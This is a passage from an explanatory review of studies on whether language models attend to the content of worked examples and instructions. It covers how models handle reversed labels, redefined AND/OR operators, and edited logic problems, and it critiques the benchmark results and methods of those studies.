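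A random label is often correct by luck, about half the time if there are two options. With every label wrong, one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points on classification, though it still did better than with no examples. Other changes tended to lower scores more than random labels did. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly.

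A sensible reader might ignore random labels because they contain no rule to learn. If the labels are consistently reversed, a model can learn to give the opposite of the usual answer. Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed increasing shares of the labels and graded models' answers against the original ones. Large models became less accurate because they had begun to follow the examples, but small models' accuracy did not fall.

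The original GPT-3 models mostly showed no such trend, probably because even the largest often scored near chance, so its accuracy had little room to fall. On one dataset, SUBJ, models of every size followed the reversed labels, and the researchers could not explain why.

Later studies also found that models can follow reversed labels, but with difficulty. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that the LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

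It is less clear whether small models can do this at all. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports that all the models it tested, including some with little over a billion parameters, learned reversed labels on some tasks. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models cannot. Its models gave the reversed label on 51.6% of film reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another, close to the 50% expected by chance. The paper also stresses that its "semantic override rate" was exactly zero, but any model would score zero because the measure counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do.

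These results weaken any general claim that models ignore the content of worked examples. They also suggest that a consistent change is a better test than a random one. If Yan and colleagues filled each slot with a different random word, as their template allows, the examples contained no new rule for the model to learn.

### When the example and the question have different patterns

In a report on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Hobbhahn and Lieberum tested whether GPT-3 answered questions about cause and effect from their content or from their form. In one task, GPT-3 was given "I washed the car because my car got dirty" and "My car got dirty because I washed the car", and had to copy whichever sentence stated cause and effect correctly. Both sentences contain the same two clauses and the same connective, so the answer depends on which clause follows BECAUSE.

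They then put the sensible sentence first in the worked example and second in the question, or the other way round. This would lead a model to choose the wrong sentence if it copied the position from the example, but would not affect a model that followed the meaning.

Across this and the other tasks, the largest GPT-3 model lost about 20 percentage points when the orders were crossed. The loss seemed greater for everyday causes and effects than for toy problems about coloured balls hitting one another. In one of the two crossed arrangements, five examples worked less well than one, which suggests the extra examples strengthened the wrong pattern.

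This is some of the most direct early evidence that a model can follow position instead of meaning. But Hobbhahn and Lieberum ran no statistical tests, and they expected later models to solve such problems by content. Their examples also fit two rules, "choose the sensible sentence" and "choose the first sentence". GPT-3 gave too much weight to position, but nothing in the examples ruled out choosing by position.

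### Misleading instructions

Researchers have also corrupted the instructions in prompts. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 instructions for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some were accurate, some described a different task, and some were irrelevant remarks. Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned most of the models on up to 256 solved problems, but for GPT-3 they put 16 worked examples in the prompt instead.

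Irrelevant instructions worked about as well as accurate ones. For GPT-3, the only change that made a significant difference was removing the instruction, which lowered performance. Yan and colleagues never tried deleting their markers.

T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% without any examples, both with a proper instruction and with a prompt that asked whether the second sentence was grammatical. All the sentences were grammatical, so it would have scored 52.7% if it had judged grammar. Averaged over many instructions, however, T0++ did better with accurate ones than with any other kind.

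The choice of answer words had a much larger effect. Reversing "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of one small model, ALBERT, by 22.2 points after 32 examples. So the meaning of some words in the prompt did affect the models, even when they made little use of the instruction.

Webson and Pavlick consider the objection that a model might understand an instruction and still not follow it. They answer that a model that ignored instructions completely would do equally well with all of them, and theirs did not. But a model that partly ignored instructions would be enough to explain the small differences between results with accurate and irrelevant ones. Webson and colleagues later found that people also disregarded irrelevant remarks, which makes this explanation more plausible.

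### Do worked examples teach a task or identify one?

Reynolds and McDonell argue that worked examples often just help a model locate a task it can already do. They tested this by having two versions of GPT-3 translate French into English. With only the names of the languages and a colon to indicate the task, the larger version had BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, of 33.3 without examples, 27.6 with one and 33.4 with ten. Ten examples in the format of the original GPT-3 paper gave only 27.9. The single example lowered the score because the model treated it as part of a continuing story.

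If this explanation is right, an error should do little harm as long as the model can still recognise the task. Much of the evidence fits this. A false sum still looks like arithmetic, while a wrong sport hides what the question is about. Larger numbers may make it clearer that the task is sorting. Two premises with [BANANA] between them and a conclusion below still look like a proof. Madaan and colleagues therefore suggest that few-shot learning might be better called "few-shot reminding".

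The explanation does not account for every result, however. Large models can learn to follow reversed labels, even though these conflict with the usual task. Invalid reasoning lowered the score of Wang and colleagues' model by nine points, although the task was still easy to recognise. Invalid steps may make a task slightly less clear, and "give the opposite answer" may itself be a known task. But if every drop in performance is attributed to a less clear task, no result can count against the explanation. Testing it requires a separate measure of how well a prompt identifies its task, and none of these studies provides one.

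Wang and colleagues also point out that if the examples were meant to teach the model to reason invalidly, it failed, because it kept reasoning validly. They warn that a model that depends so heavily on what it already knows may miss unusual but important information in the prompt.

### Do strong models use worked examples at all?

The case that they don't comes mainly from mathematics. As the previous section described, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found that capable models did as well or better without examples once the scoring was fair. Its researchers also tried better examples, written by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These generally improved on the standard examples but rarely beat a prompt with none. The researchers conclude that strong models tend to ignore worked examples, and they point out that Qwen2.5-7B directed little attention to that part of the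 prompt. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one.)

Their appendix complicates this conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same accuracy on 1,319 arithmetic problems with eight examples as with none. It made 183 errors without examples and 182 with them, but it got only 91 problems wrong both times. Adding the examples therefore corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong, which together are about 14% of the problems. This doesn't mean that the model learned from the examples, since almost any change to a prompt may flip some answers.

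Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found that examples can lower a model's accuracy. Mathstral-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, solved 83.8% of GSM8K problems without examples and at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset. When the examples were solutions the model had written itself, it scored between 81.6% and 83.6%. The researchers infer that human-written examples distract the model by making it adapt to an unfamiliar style. If the model had ignored its examples, its score would have been the same in all three cases.

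This effect varies by model. Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen2.5-7B scored at most 83.4% with dataset examples and 88.6% without any, but their table includes a score of 87.6% with four examples. Examples raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to as much as 80.3%. Simply starting its response with "Let's think step by step" gave a slightly higher score of 81.4%.

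All these models date from 2024, and neither study tested logic problems. Qiu and colleagues included logic problems and some newer models, and found that distracting but correct examples could still lower accuracy. It is therefore safer to say that many strong models no longer need examples to reason, but that the style and content of an example can still disrupt their reasoning.

For connectives, this means that a steady score can have very different causes. If a model takes only the layout of the answer from an example, a corrupted AND in that example cannot affect its reasoning. Models that rely on the examples are the most likely to show an effect. Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B were among the models that gained from worked examples in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. Yan and colleagues tested models of the same names and sizes, and both lost a few points on the science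 questions when random words replaced the connectives.

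## Can a model follow a new definition of AND or OR?

Some recent models can usually follow a new definition of AND or OR, especially if they reason at length before answering. Older models, and some newer ones that answer at once, often keep the usual meaning or give the same answer under any definition. Yan and colleagues took such a failure as evidence that models don't understand AND and OR. But a model that reverts to the usual meaning must have learned it, so some of these failures are evidence against the idea that models treat a connective as only a placeholder.

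### Swapping the two definitions

Besides changing the markers, Yan and colleagues changed what the words meant. After the worked examples, they told each model that AND and OR had traded meanings, and they gave the Wikipedia definition of each word under the other's name. In shortened wording, the prompt looked like this:

```
[Worked examples, with AND and OR in their usual senses]

The meanings of AND and OR have been swapped.
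AND: true when at least one part is true.
OR: true only when both parts are true.
Use these definitions to answer the next question.
```

Under these definitions, a step that needs both premises should use OR. For the problem about the constellation Leo, a model that follows the instruction should write "Leo is a constellation [OR] constellations contain stars" and then infer that Leo contains stars. The researchers counted how often the models swapped the words this way.

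The small models followed the new definitions less than 1% of the time, and the large ones less than 5%. An explicit instruction to exchange the words helped, but less than the researchers had hoped, and they give no figure. After they showed the models an example of the exchange, with one proof step written first with AND and then with OR, the large models' rate rose to about 40–50%.

That rise is little evidence about how models handle logic, because replacing one word with another after seeing it done is a text-editing task on which a search-and-replace command would score 100%.

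The lower rates are also hard to interpret, since they count words rather than correct answers. A model could understand the new definitions, answer correctly and still copy [AND] from the examples into its proof. Yan and colleagues report no accuracy for this test.

### The worked examples kept the old meanings

The prompt was also inconsistent, because the new definitions of AND and OR came just after several proofs that used the old ones. Yan and colleagues print a response from the largest model, Qwen 200B, that includes an apology for a possible misunderstanding and the observation that the examples "don't adhere to the new definitions". The response then correctly describes the new OR as requiring both conditions to be true.

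One response can't show how often this happened, but here the model identified the conflict and stated the swapped meaning. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had learned only which words tend to occur together.

Later experiments suggest that an instruction that works well by itself can fail when there is such a conflict. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one ordinary word as another and then measured how it would finish a sentence. For example, if "letter" means "mouse", the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray ..." should end with "letter". Across 870 word pairs, the redefinition raised the average probability of the instructed word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%.

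The model went back to preferring "mouse" when a single sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the redefinition and the question. The extra sentence had little effect when there was no redefinition. Yan and colleagues' prompts contained several proofs that used AND in its old sense, which are similar evidence about how the prompt's author uses the word.

In one condition of *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told models to answer every question with "USA" but added a varying number of conversation turns, up to 50, in which the model appeared to have answered "EU". With three turns, only six of the 13 models followed instructions of this type more than half the time. Average compliance rates ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B.

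On average, models followed instructions that called for varied responses, such as translations, 43% of the time, compared with 27% for instructions that called for a fixed reply. The marker [AND] is more like a fixed reply, since it appears in the same form in every example.

Neither experiment reproduces Yan and colleagues' prompt exactly. In both, the contrary evidence came after the instruction, whereas Yan and colleagues put the new definitions after the examples, where they might have more influence. Still, Yan and colleagues' rates of under 5% come from prompts in which the definitions conflicted with the pattern in the examples, so they don't show how well the models would have followed the definitions alone.

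### Redefining an operator in a short question

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, wrote 30 short questions about digital logic and gave them to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the questions redefined an operator or a logic gate. On those, Claude and ChatGPT each scored 85.7% and Gemini scored 71.4%.

One question defined "AB" as "A + B" and required the model to simplify AB + A'B. In the usual notation, two letters side by side mean AND, a plus sign means OR, A' means "not A", and 1 means "true". The definition therefore gives the notation for AND the meaning of OR. Here are both ways of working it out:

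```
Usual meaning: AB is "A and B"
AB + A'B = (A + A')B
         = 1B
         = B

Meaning in the prompt: AB is "A or B"
AB + A'B = (A + B) + (A' + B)
         = A + A' + B
         = 1
```

Both derivations use the fact that "A or not A" is always true. When B is false, the expression is false under the usual meaning but true under the new one. ChatGPT and Gemini answered B, while Claude applied the new definition.

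Thota and colleagues' table labels this item "Custom operator". If the prompt omitted that label, "AB = A + B" could also be an ordinary equation, which holds only when A and B have the same value. The expression would still simplify to B under that reading, so the two models marked wrong would have been right.

The scoring of another item is uncertain. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, but the prompt stated that it "outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1". Claude rejected this and used the standard truth table. Thota and colleagues count that as a failure *if* the scoring requires models to follow the prompt, but a reader could reasonably take the sentence as a mistake about NAND gates instead of a new definition. This is the only redefinition they list Claude as failing, so Claude's score on the redefinitions depends on how this item is scored.

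The sample is also very small. The percentages correspond to six, six and five correct answers out of seven, and six out of seven is compatible with a true success rate from about 50% to 97%.

Thota and colleagues nonetheless call reversion to the usual meaning the most prevalent error. Their breakdown of errors doesn't support this well. The error types should account for all of each model's wrong answers, but they add up to only 33.3% for Claude and 66.6% for ChatGPT. Gemini's add up to 100%, but the list of failures includes eight of its answers, while its overall score of 80% implies six. The safest conclusion is that these models usually, but not always, followed a new definition.

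### A model can only revert to a meaning it has

The wrong answer to the "AB" question, "B", is more informative than the scores. If the question did redefine the operator, "B" is the answer that the usual meaning of AND produces. Nothing in particular would lead a model to that answer if it treated "AB" as two letters in some unspecified relation.

An older test shows a similar pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task in which the prompt redefines π as 462 and the model must choose 4 or 3 as its first digit. Every family of models scored above chance at its smallest size, but more than half fell to chance or below at their largest. Scores below chance suggest that the usual value of π influenced the answers, since guessing would produce scores near chance. The task was based on the premise that the conventional meaning would be more strongly established in larger models and so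 harder to override. The small models may have done well by repeating a digit from the prompt.

Researchers can test whether a model treats a connective as a placeholder by giving a new rule to a familiar symbol and to an unfamiliar one. If it does, the model should apply the rule equally easily to both. If the model has learned what the familiar symbol means, the old meaning should make the new rule harder to apply to that symbol.

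Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, made this comparison with computer programs. They gave models the formal rules of a small programming language and had them work out the final values of a program's variables. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, including && (AND) with || (OR), plus with minus, and "less than" with "greater than". In another, symbols from a rarely used ancient script replaced the familiar ones, but the operations stayed the same. The table gives percent accuracy on 162 human-written programs, using one of the two rule formats tested.

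| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with chain of thought | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with chain of thought | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

In this format, every model tested except Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with swapped meanings than with new symbols, often by a wide margin. This is hard to explain if models treated the familiar symbols only as placeholders. The new symbols had a disadvantage, because models split each one into several tokens and the programs became longer.

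The models could generally read the rules, and most of their trouble was in applying them. In a preliminary multiple-choice test, most models matched formal rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, even when the rules swapped the meanings of symbols.

Gemini's success did not extend to much longer, randomly generated programs, where it scored 69% with the usual meanings, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped meanings. So even a model that can override a familiar meaning may fail to keep doing so through a long calculation.

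*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, seems to point to the opposite conclusion. It used the same language, but the models only had to judge whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On human-written programs, the median drop in accuracy was 32 percentage points with new symbols and 19 with swapped meanings.

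The difference probably comes from the choice of errors. Of the five kinds inserted into the programs, only division by zero directly involves a symbol whose meaning was swapped. A "break" outside a loop, for example, is just as easy to spot when plus means minus, but harder to spot when an unfamiliar symbol replaces the word. Division errors made up a sixth of the programs, so a model that missed all of them would lose about 17 points. The three strongest models lost between 18 and 27 points under swapped meanings. Two of them did worse with swapped meanings than with new symbols, as the reversion argument predicts.

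This argument has limits for AND and OR. Thimmaiah and colleagues changed many operators at once, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from && and ||. A model might also revert to a familiar answer rather than to the meaning of a word. For example, AB + A'B is a standard exercise, so a model could remember that it simplifies to B without working it out.

The argument does not cover every failure either. When Yan and colleagues' models kept writing [AND], they may have been reverting to its usual meaning, but they may equally have been copying a marker from the examples. The low exchange rates fit both explanations.

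### The same statements with opposite correct answers

A model can answer a single redefined question correctly by guessing. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) therefore asks each question twice, under different rules that make opposite answers correct. The test covers modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, and leaves AND and OR with their ordinary meanings. It is relevant to redefinition because the wording of the problem stays fixed while the stated rules change.

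Modal logic describes possible situations, called worlds, and specifies which worlds are accessible from which. A statement is necessary if it holds at every accessible world. In one pair of problems, a signal is active and an alarm is sounding at the current world. The model must decide whether every world accessible from the current one has access to a world where both are true.

Under one rule, access always works in both directions, so every accessible world has access back to the current one and the answer is yes. Under the other rule, access is transitive (two steps can always be combined into one), but there may be no way back. The second world might have access only to itself, and its alarm might be silent, so the answer is no.

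Other pairs changed whether objects can appear or disappear between worlds. The main test had 160 pairs, 80 of each type. Automated theorem provers checked the correct answers.

Andrieu and Sileo scored strict pair accuracy, so a model got credit only if both answers in a pair were right. Several simple strategies have known scores on this measure:

- A model that always answers "yes" scores 0%, because every pair has one "yes" and one "no".
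- A model that guesses each answer independently scores 25% on average, since it has a one-in-two chance of being right each time.
- A model that looks only at the rule scores 50%. It might always answer "yes" when access works both ways and "no" when it is transitive. Each rule is the one that makes the answer "yes" in half of the pairs, so this strategy gets both answers right in half of them and both wrong in the rest.

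To score above 50%, a model must therefore attend to the statement as well as the rule. The table gives strict pair accuracy in percent. The models answered without reasoning first, except where noted.

| Model | Access between worlds | Objects appearing or disappearing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.2 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.5 | 35.0 | 21.2 |
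| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8 | 46.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.2 | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning mode | 91.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 |

Claude Sonnet 5's score understates its logical ability because it gave two readable answers for only 72.5% of the pairs. It was right on 89.7% of those pairs.

The DeepSeek models scored far below the 25% expected from guessing because they usually gave the same answer to both members of a pair. In a larger set of problems about access, V4 Flash changed its answer in only 6.4% of pairs. Under one rule in that set, it accepted 98.8% of correct statements but rejected only 3.1% of incorrect ones.

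This looks more like a habit of answering "yes" than a return to a usual meaning. When Andrieu and Sileo left out the rules about access, the models' answers tended to fit familiar systems of modal logic, which suggests that the models do have usual meanings. But these meanings did not reliably predict the errors that models made when the prompt stated a rule. An unchanged answer is therefore evidence of a return to the old meaning only if the old meaning would give that answer.

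The way a prompt expresses a rule can matter too. On 50 pairs, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38% when the prompt named a property of access, 6% when it spelled the property out in words and 44% when it used a formal notation. Two other models scored only 10% with the spelled-out version, though this was slightly better than they did with the name. This could be a problem for tests of AND, because a new meaning often has no familiar name, so the prompt has to spell it out.

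### Reasoning before answering

On the same prompts, V4 Flash rose from 4.4% when it answered directly to 88.1% in reasoning mode. The model evidently had most of the knowledge it needed to apply the rules, but did not use it when it answered directly. GPT-5.6 Luna also improved in reasoning mode, from 18.2% to 63.7% on 400 pairs about access. It is therefore risky to infer from a wrong direct answer that a model cannot use a definition.

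Reasoning also helped models follow instructions despite a contrary pattern. In Camassa and Shiller's test with fixed replies, it raised the rate of following instructions from 17% to 64% for GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 68% for Hermes-4 70B. But Hermes sometimes reasoned that it should follow the instruction and still gave the wrong reply.

A model's written reasoning can also use conditions that are not in the prompt. Andrieu and Sileo print a short derivation by GPT-4.1 for a problem in which every world has access to itself. GPT-4.1 also treated access as transitive, and so accepted a statement that did not follow.

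Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found errors of this sort in models trained to reason at length. They altered well-known problems so that the familiar solution no longer worked. In their version of the rabbit puzzle that illustrates the Fibonacci sequence, the rabbits were "permanently infertile". A reasoning model treated them as temporarily infertile and produced the usual sequence.

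Jang and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 34 altered competition problems. In attempts where the model had recognised the new condition, QwQ-32B was right 49.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 59.1%. The margins of error overlap, but QwQ-32B also did worse on a second set of 50 problems.

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested the same two models on swapped operators. With the rule format in the table above, QwQ-32B scored 71%, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 8% even with a chain of thought. When the rules broke each calculation into smaller steps, QwQ-32B scored only 7% and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 3%. Training a model to reason at length can help it apply a new definition, but QwQ-32B lost almost all of that benefit when the same language's rules were written in a different format.

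## Does the answer change when the connective in the question changes?

The answer usually changes, at least when the edit also changes the correct answer, but the new answer is often wrong. In one test, Gemma3-27B gave the old answer to only 19 of 69 edited problems. It had solved 80% of the original problems, so it would have kept far more of its old answers if it had responded only to the position of each connective. The clearest exception is NEITHER/NOR, which several models treated almost as if it were not there.

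### A changed question can have a new correct answer

Replacing AND with OR in the question can change the correct answer, while changing the worked examples does not. When the correct answer changes, a model that ignores the connective still gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets at most one right. When the correct answer stays the same, that model looks stable. Edits that preserve the correct answer can therefore show that a model is unreliable, but only edits that change it can show whether the model uses the connective.

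### Editing the logic and checking it with a solver

It is easy to change more than one intends when editing English by hand. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, therefore made their edits in logical notation. They used FOLIO, whose problems ask whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain, and AR-LSAT, a set of puzzles from the American law school admission test. Each edit took three steps:

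1. A program changed one operator. OR became AND, exclusive OR ("one but not both") and ordinary OR traded places, or NOT disappeared.
2. A solver worked out the correct answer to the edited problem.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the affected English sentence to match the new logic, using the original sentence as a guide.

The researchers also allowed AND to become OR in AR-LSAT, but not in FOLIO, because AND often helps identify something in FOLIO's formulas, as in "this is a game and it is The Legend of Zelda".

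Their translation prompt includes this example from AR-LSAT, with the notation put into words here:

```
Before
Logic:   L is eighth OR H is eighth
English: The eighth composition performed is either L or H.

After
Logic:   L is eighth XOR H is eighth   (XOR = exclusive OR)
English: The eighth composition performed is either L or H,
         but not both.
```

If the compositions are performed one at a time, L and H can't both be eighth, so "but not both" rules out nothing. A solver would correctly classify this edit as label-preserving, but the edit doesn't test whether a model can distinguish inclusive from exclusive OR. Thatikonda and colleagues don't report how many edits were like this or separate their results by operator. Some of the effects below may come mainly from deleting NOT, which often reverses a fact.

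### Accuracy stayed the same while answers flipped

The researchers began with edits that left the correct answer unchanged, which were possible for 68 of their 117 FOLIO problems. Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, scored 81.20% before the first edit and 82.05% after it, a difference of one problem. Both scores cover all 117 problems, using the original result for any problem that wasn't edited.

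Answers flipped on 11 of the 68 edited problems (16.18%), six from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. Only 26 problems allowed a second edit, and answers to seven of those flipped relative to the original. Overall accuracy was again 82.05%.

Thatikonda and colleagues may be right to conclude that models don't reliably base their reasoning on a problem's logical structure. But the changed answers don't support the idea that models register only position, because a model that ignored the operators should have given the same answers.

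It is also unclear how many flips the edits caused. The models generated text with a little randomness, and the researchers did not rerun the unedited problems to see how many answers would flip anyway. They also do not report testing rewordings that keep the operators unchanged. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, adding worked examples flipped about 14% of one model's arithmetic answers with almost no change in accuracy, so a 16% flip rate is not remarkable. The researchers also do not mark the 16% rate as statistically significant.

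One of the paper's own results suggests that random variation caused some of the flips. When the models generated several responses to each problem before giving a final answer, Gemma3-27B's flip rate fell to 10.29%, and the smallest model, Gemma3-1B, went from 41.18% to 2.94%. If the edits alone had caused the flips, extra responses should not have removed so many. However, Gemma3-1B still scored only 41%, so its flip rate may have fallen because it tended to give the same answer whatever the problem.

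Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasons at length by default, flipped its answer on eight of the 68 problems. The same model had rewritten the edited sentences, which might have made them easier for it to read.

A third dataset, Logical Deduction, is sometimes harder to interpret because its edits change order instead of connectives. For example, an edit might move a book from the right of another to its left. Gemma3-27B flipped on 9.68% of these problems and Gemini on 0.8%. We can learn little about connectives from these figures, but they show that flip rates depend heavily on the type of problem.

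### When the correct answer changes

Thatikonda and colleagues also made 69 single edits to 50 FOLIO problems. Each edit changed the correct answer. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the edits, and how often it gave the old answer to an edited problem. The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows how often a model would give the old answer if its errors were split evenly between the two wrong labels.

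| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gave old answer (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 54.0 | 26.7 | 36.2 | 36.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.0 | 42.7 | 30.4 | 28.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 74.0 | 58.0 | 29.0 | 21.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 80.0 | 56.7 | 27.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.0 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.0 | 71.3 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 58.0 | 53.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |

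Gemma3-27B lost 23.33 points. The researchers suggest that such losses may occur because models rely on patterns associated with the original questions and answers. They tested whether each model gave the old answer more than 10% of the time, but that threshold is too low. With three possible labels, the old answer is one of only two wrong answers, so a model that makes many mistakes will often give it by accident.

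The excess over chance is small. It is largest for Llama 3 8B and Gemma3-12B, at about six of the 69 problems each, and it is close to zero for three of the other models. (The comparison is approximate, because the accuracy scores give each original problem equal weight, while the old-answer rates give each edit equal weight.)

If the models had not detected the edits, they would have given the old answer about as often as they had answered correctly before. Qwen3-4B would have given it 94% of the time, but did so 16% of the time. The models evidently detected most of the edits but often failed to infer their consequences.

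New wording alone doesn't explain the losses, because Gemma3-27B's accuracy rose by 3.55 points when a single edit left the correct answer unchanged. Thatikonda and colleagues point out that reaching a new answer often takes substantially different reasoning, so the edited problems may be harder. They could have checked this by giving models the edited problems alongside unrelated problems of the same difficulty. Strict pair accuracy would also have shown how often a model solved both versions.

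Qwen3-4B lost almost 23 points on FOLIO but only 0.3 on Logical Deduction, where the edits reversed an order or swapped "equal" and "not equal". So it can adapt to a changed relation in a familiar kind of puzzle. It is unclear whether the drop on FOLIO comes from the connectives or from the difficulty of the problems.

Models may have memorized some of the old answers, because FOLIO is public. Memorization is a known problem with famous puzzles. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution to an altered version about a fifth of the time. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), models averaged 84.9% on real riddles and 50.7% on altered ones that no longer contained a trick, although Gemini 3.1 Pro usually adapted. These alterations did not target connectives, and FOLIO problems are much less famous than riddles.

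### Faulty sentences and the two meanings of "or"

The solver guarantees the answer to the edited formula, but the model is given an English sentence, which may not match the formula. Three annotators checked 90 of the rewritten sentences and accepted 89 by majority vote. The one they rejected was among the 30 from FOLIO. At that rate, about two of the 69 label-changing edits would be faulty, which is too few to explain a loss of 23 points. With only 30 FOLIO sentences checked, though, the true error rate could easily be somewhat higher.

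Ambiguity is a more awkward problem. The prompt for rewriting AR-LSAT sentences treats "either L or H" as ordinary OR, allowing both, but many people would already read it as "one but not both". A model that reads it that way has no reason to change its answer when "but not both" is added or removed, and its answer may then be marked wrong because it doesn't match the solver's label.

Reasoning before answering also affects how models read "or". Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, gave models sentences with "or" and asked whether they would conclude that the speaker meant "not both". Qwen3-8B drew that conclusion 36.4 percentage points less often when it reasoned before answering. GPT-5 drew it 18.8 points less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. Reasoning led 30 of 40 open models to read "some", "or" or both more literally, while four moved the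 other way.

Replacing OR with exclusive OR can therefore change the question for a model in reasoning mode but not when that model answers directly. Researchers can avoid the problem by writing "or both" or "but not both" in every version.

### Why NEITHER/NOR is the harder test

In *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) put the connective in the answer options instead of the premises. Each everyday question has four options, and each option combines two possible answers. One question asks where Sammy might go to find people. These are the correct options under each connective:

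- local events AND social venues
- local events OR empty parks
- NEITHER quiet retreats NOR empty parks

AND requires both answers to be plausible, OR requires at least one, and NEITHER/NOR requires both to be implausible. In a fourth, mixed condition, the four options can have different connectives. The table shows percent accuracy on the human-checked part of the test. Guessing would score 25%. All models except the last answered without examples or training on the task.

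| Model | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | 62.2 | 13.9 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.8 | 71.2 | 14.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.6 | 68.8 | 13.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0 | 76.2 | 23.9 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.5 | 69.8 | 39.9 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the task | 93.6 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 91.6 |

The scores for AND and OR don't show that models read those words, because a model could get the same scores by always picking the most plausible pair. When all four options use AND, only the correct one contains two plausible answers. When they all use OR, only the correct one contains any.

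The same strategy fails under NEITHER/NOR, where the most plausible pair is always wrong. Three models scored about 14%, well below chance, so they were not guessing. When asked where to buy a glass of wine, Llama 3.1 8B chose "NEITHER licensed restaurant NOR home kitchen", which rules out the restaurant, the obvious place to buy one. One would expect this from a model that matches answers to the question and gives the connective little weight.

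Junias and Pacheco tested that model on the connectives more directly. They told it which answers were plausible and asked whether the combination satisfied the rule. It was right 69.2% of the time for AND, 58.8% for NEITHER/NOR and 51.6% for OR. The low score for OR supports the suspicion that the model's 62.2% for OR in the main test did not depend much on the word "OR".

Llama 3.1 8B had most of the knowledge it needed. In a follow-up, *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) had it judge each possible answer separately, and a solver then applied the connectives. The macro-F1 score on NEITHER/NOR (an average over the four answer letters, close to accuracy here) rose from 13.9 with the best ordinary prompt to 76.8. The solver also used the fact that exactly one option was correct. Without that information, the overall score was 3.6 points lower, so most of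 the gain came from applying the rule correctly.

Human judgments, used in place of the automatic ones, confirmed only 73.6% of the NEITHER/NOR labels, compared with 89.2% for AND and 96.4% for OR. Human accuracy on NEITHER/NOR was 70%, but this was measured on only ten questions. Label errors alone can't explain a score as low as 14%, but they make it hard to say how well a perfect reader would score.

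The models in the table also had to reply with a single letter. Reasoning before answering greatly helped two of the models Andrieu and Sileo tested, so the newer Gemini models might also do much better if they could reason first. A written chain of thought made little difference for older models. Even Llama 3.3 70B still scored below 25 on the NEITHER/NOR questions when it used one.

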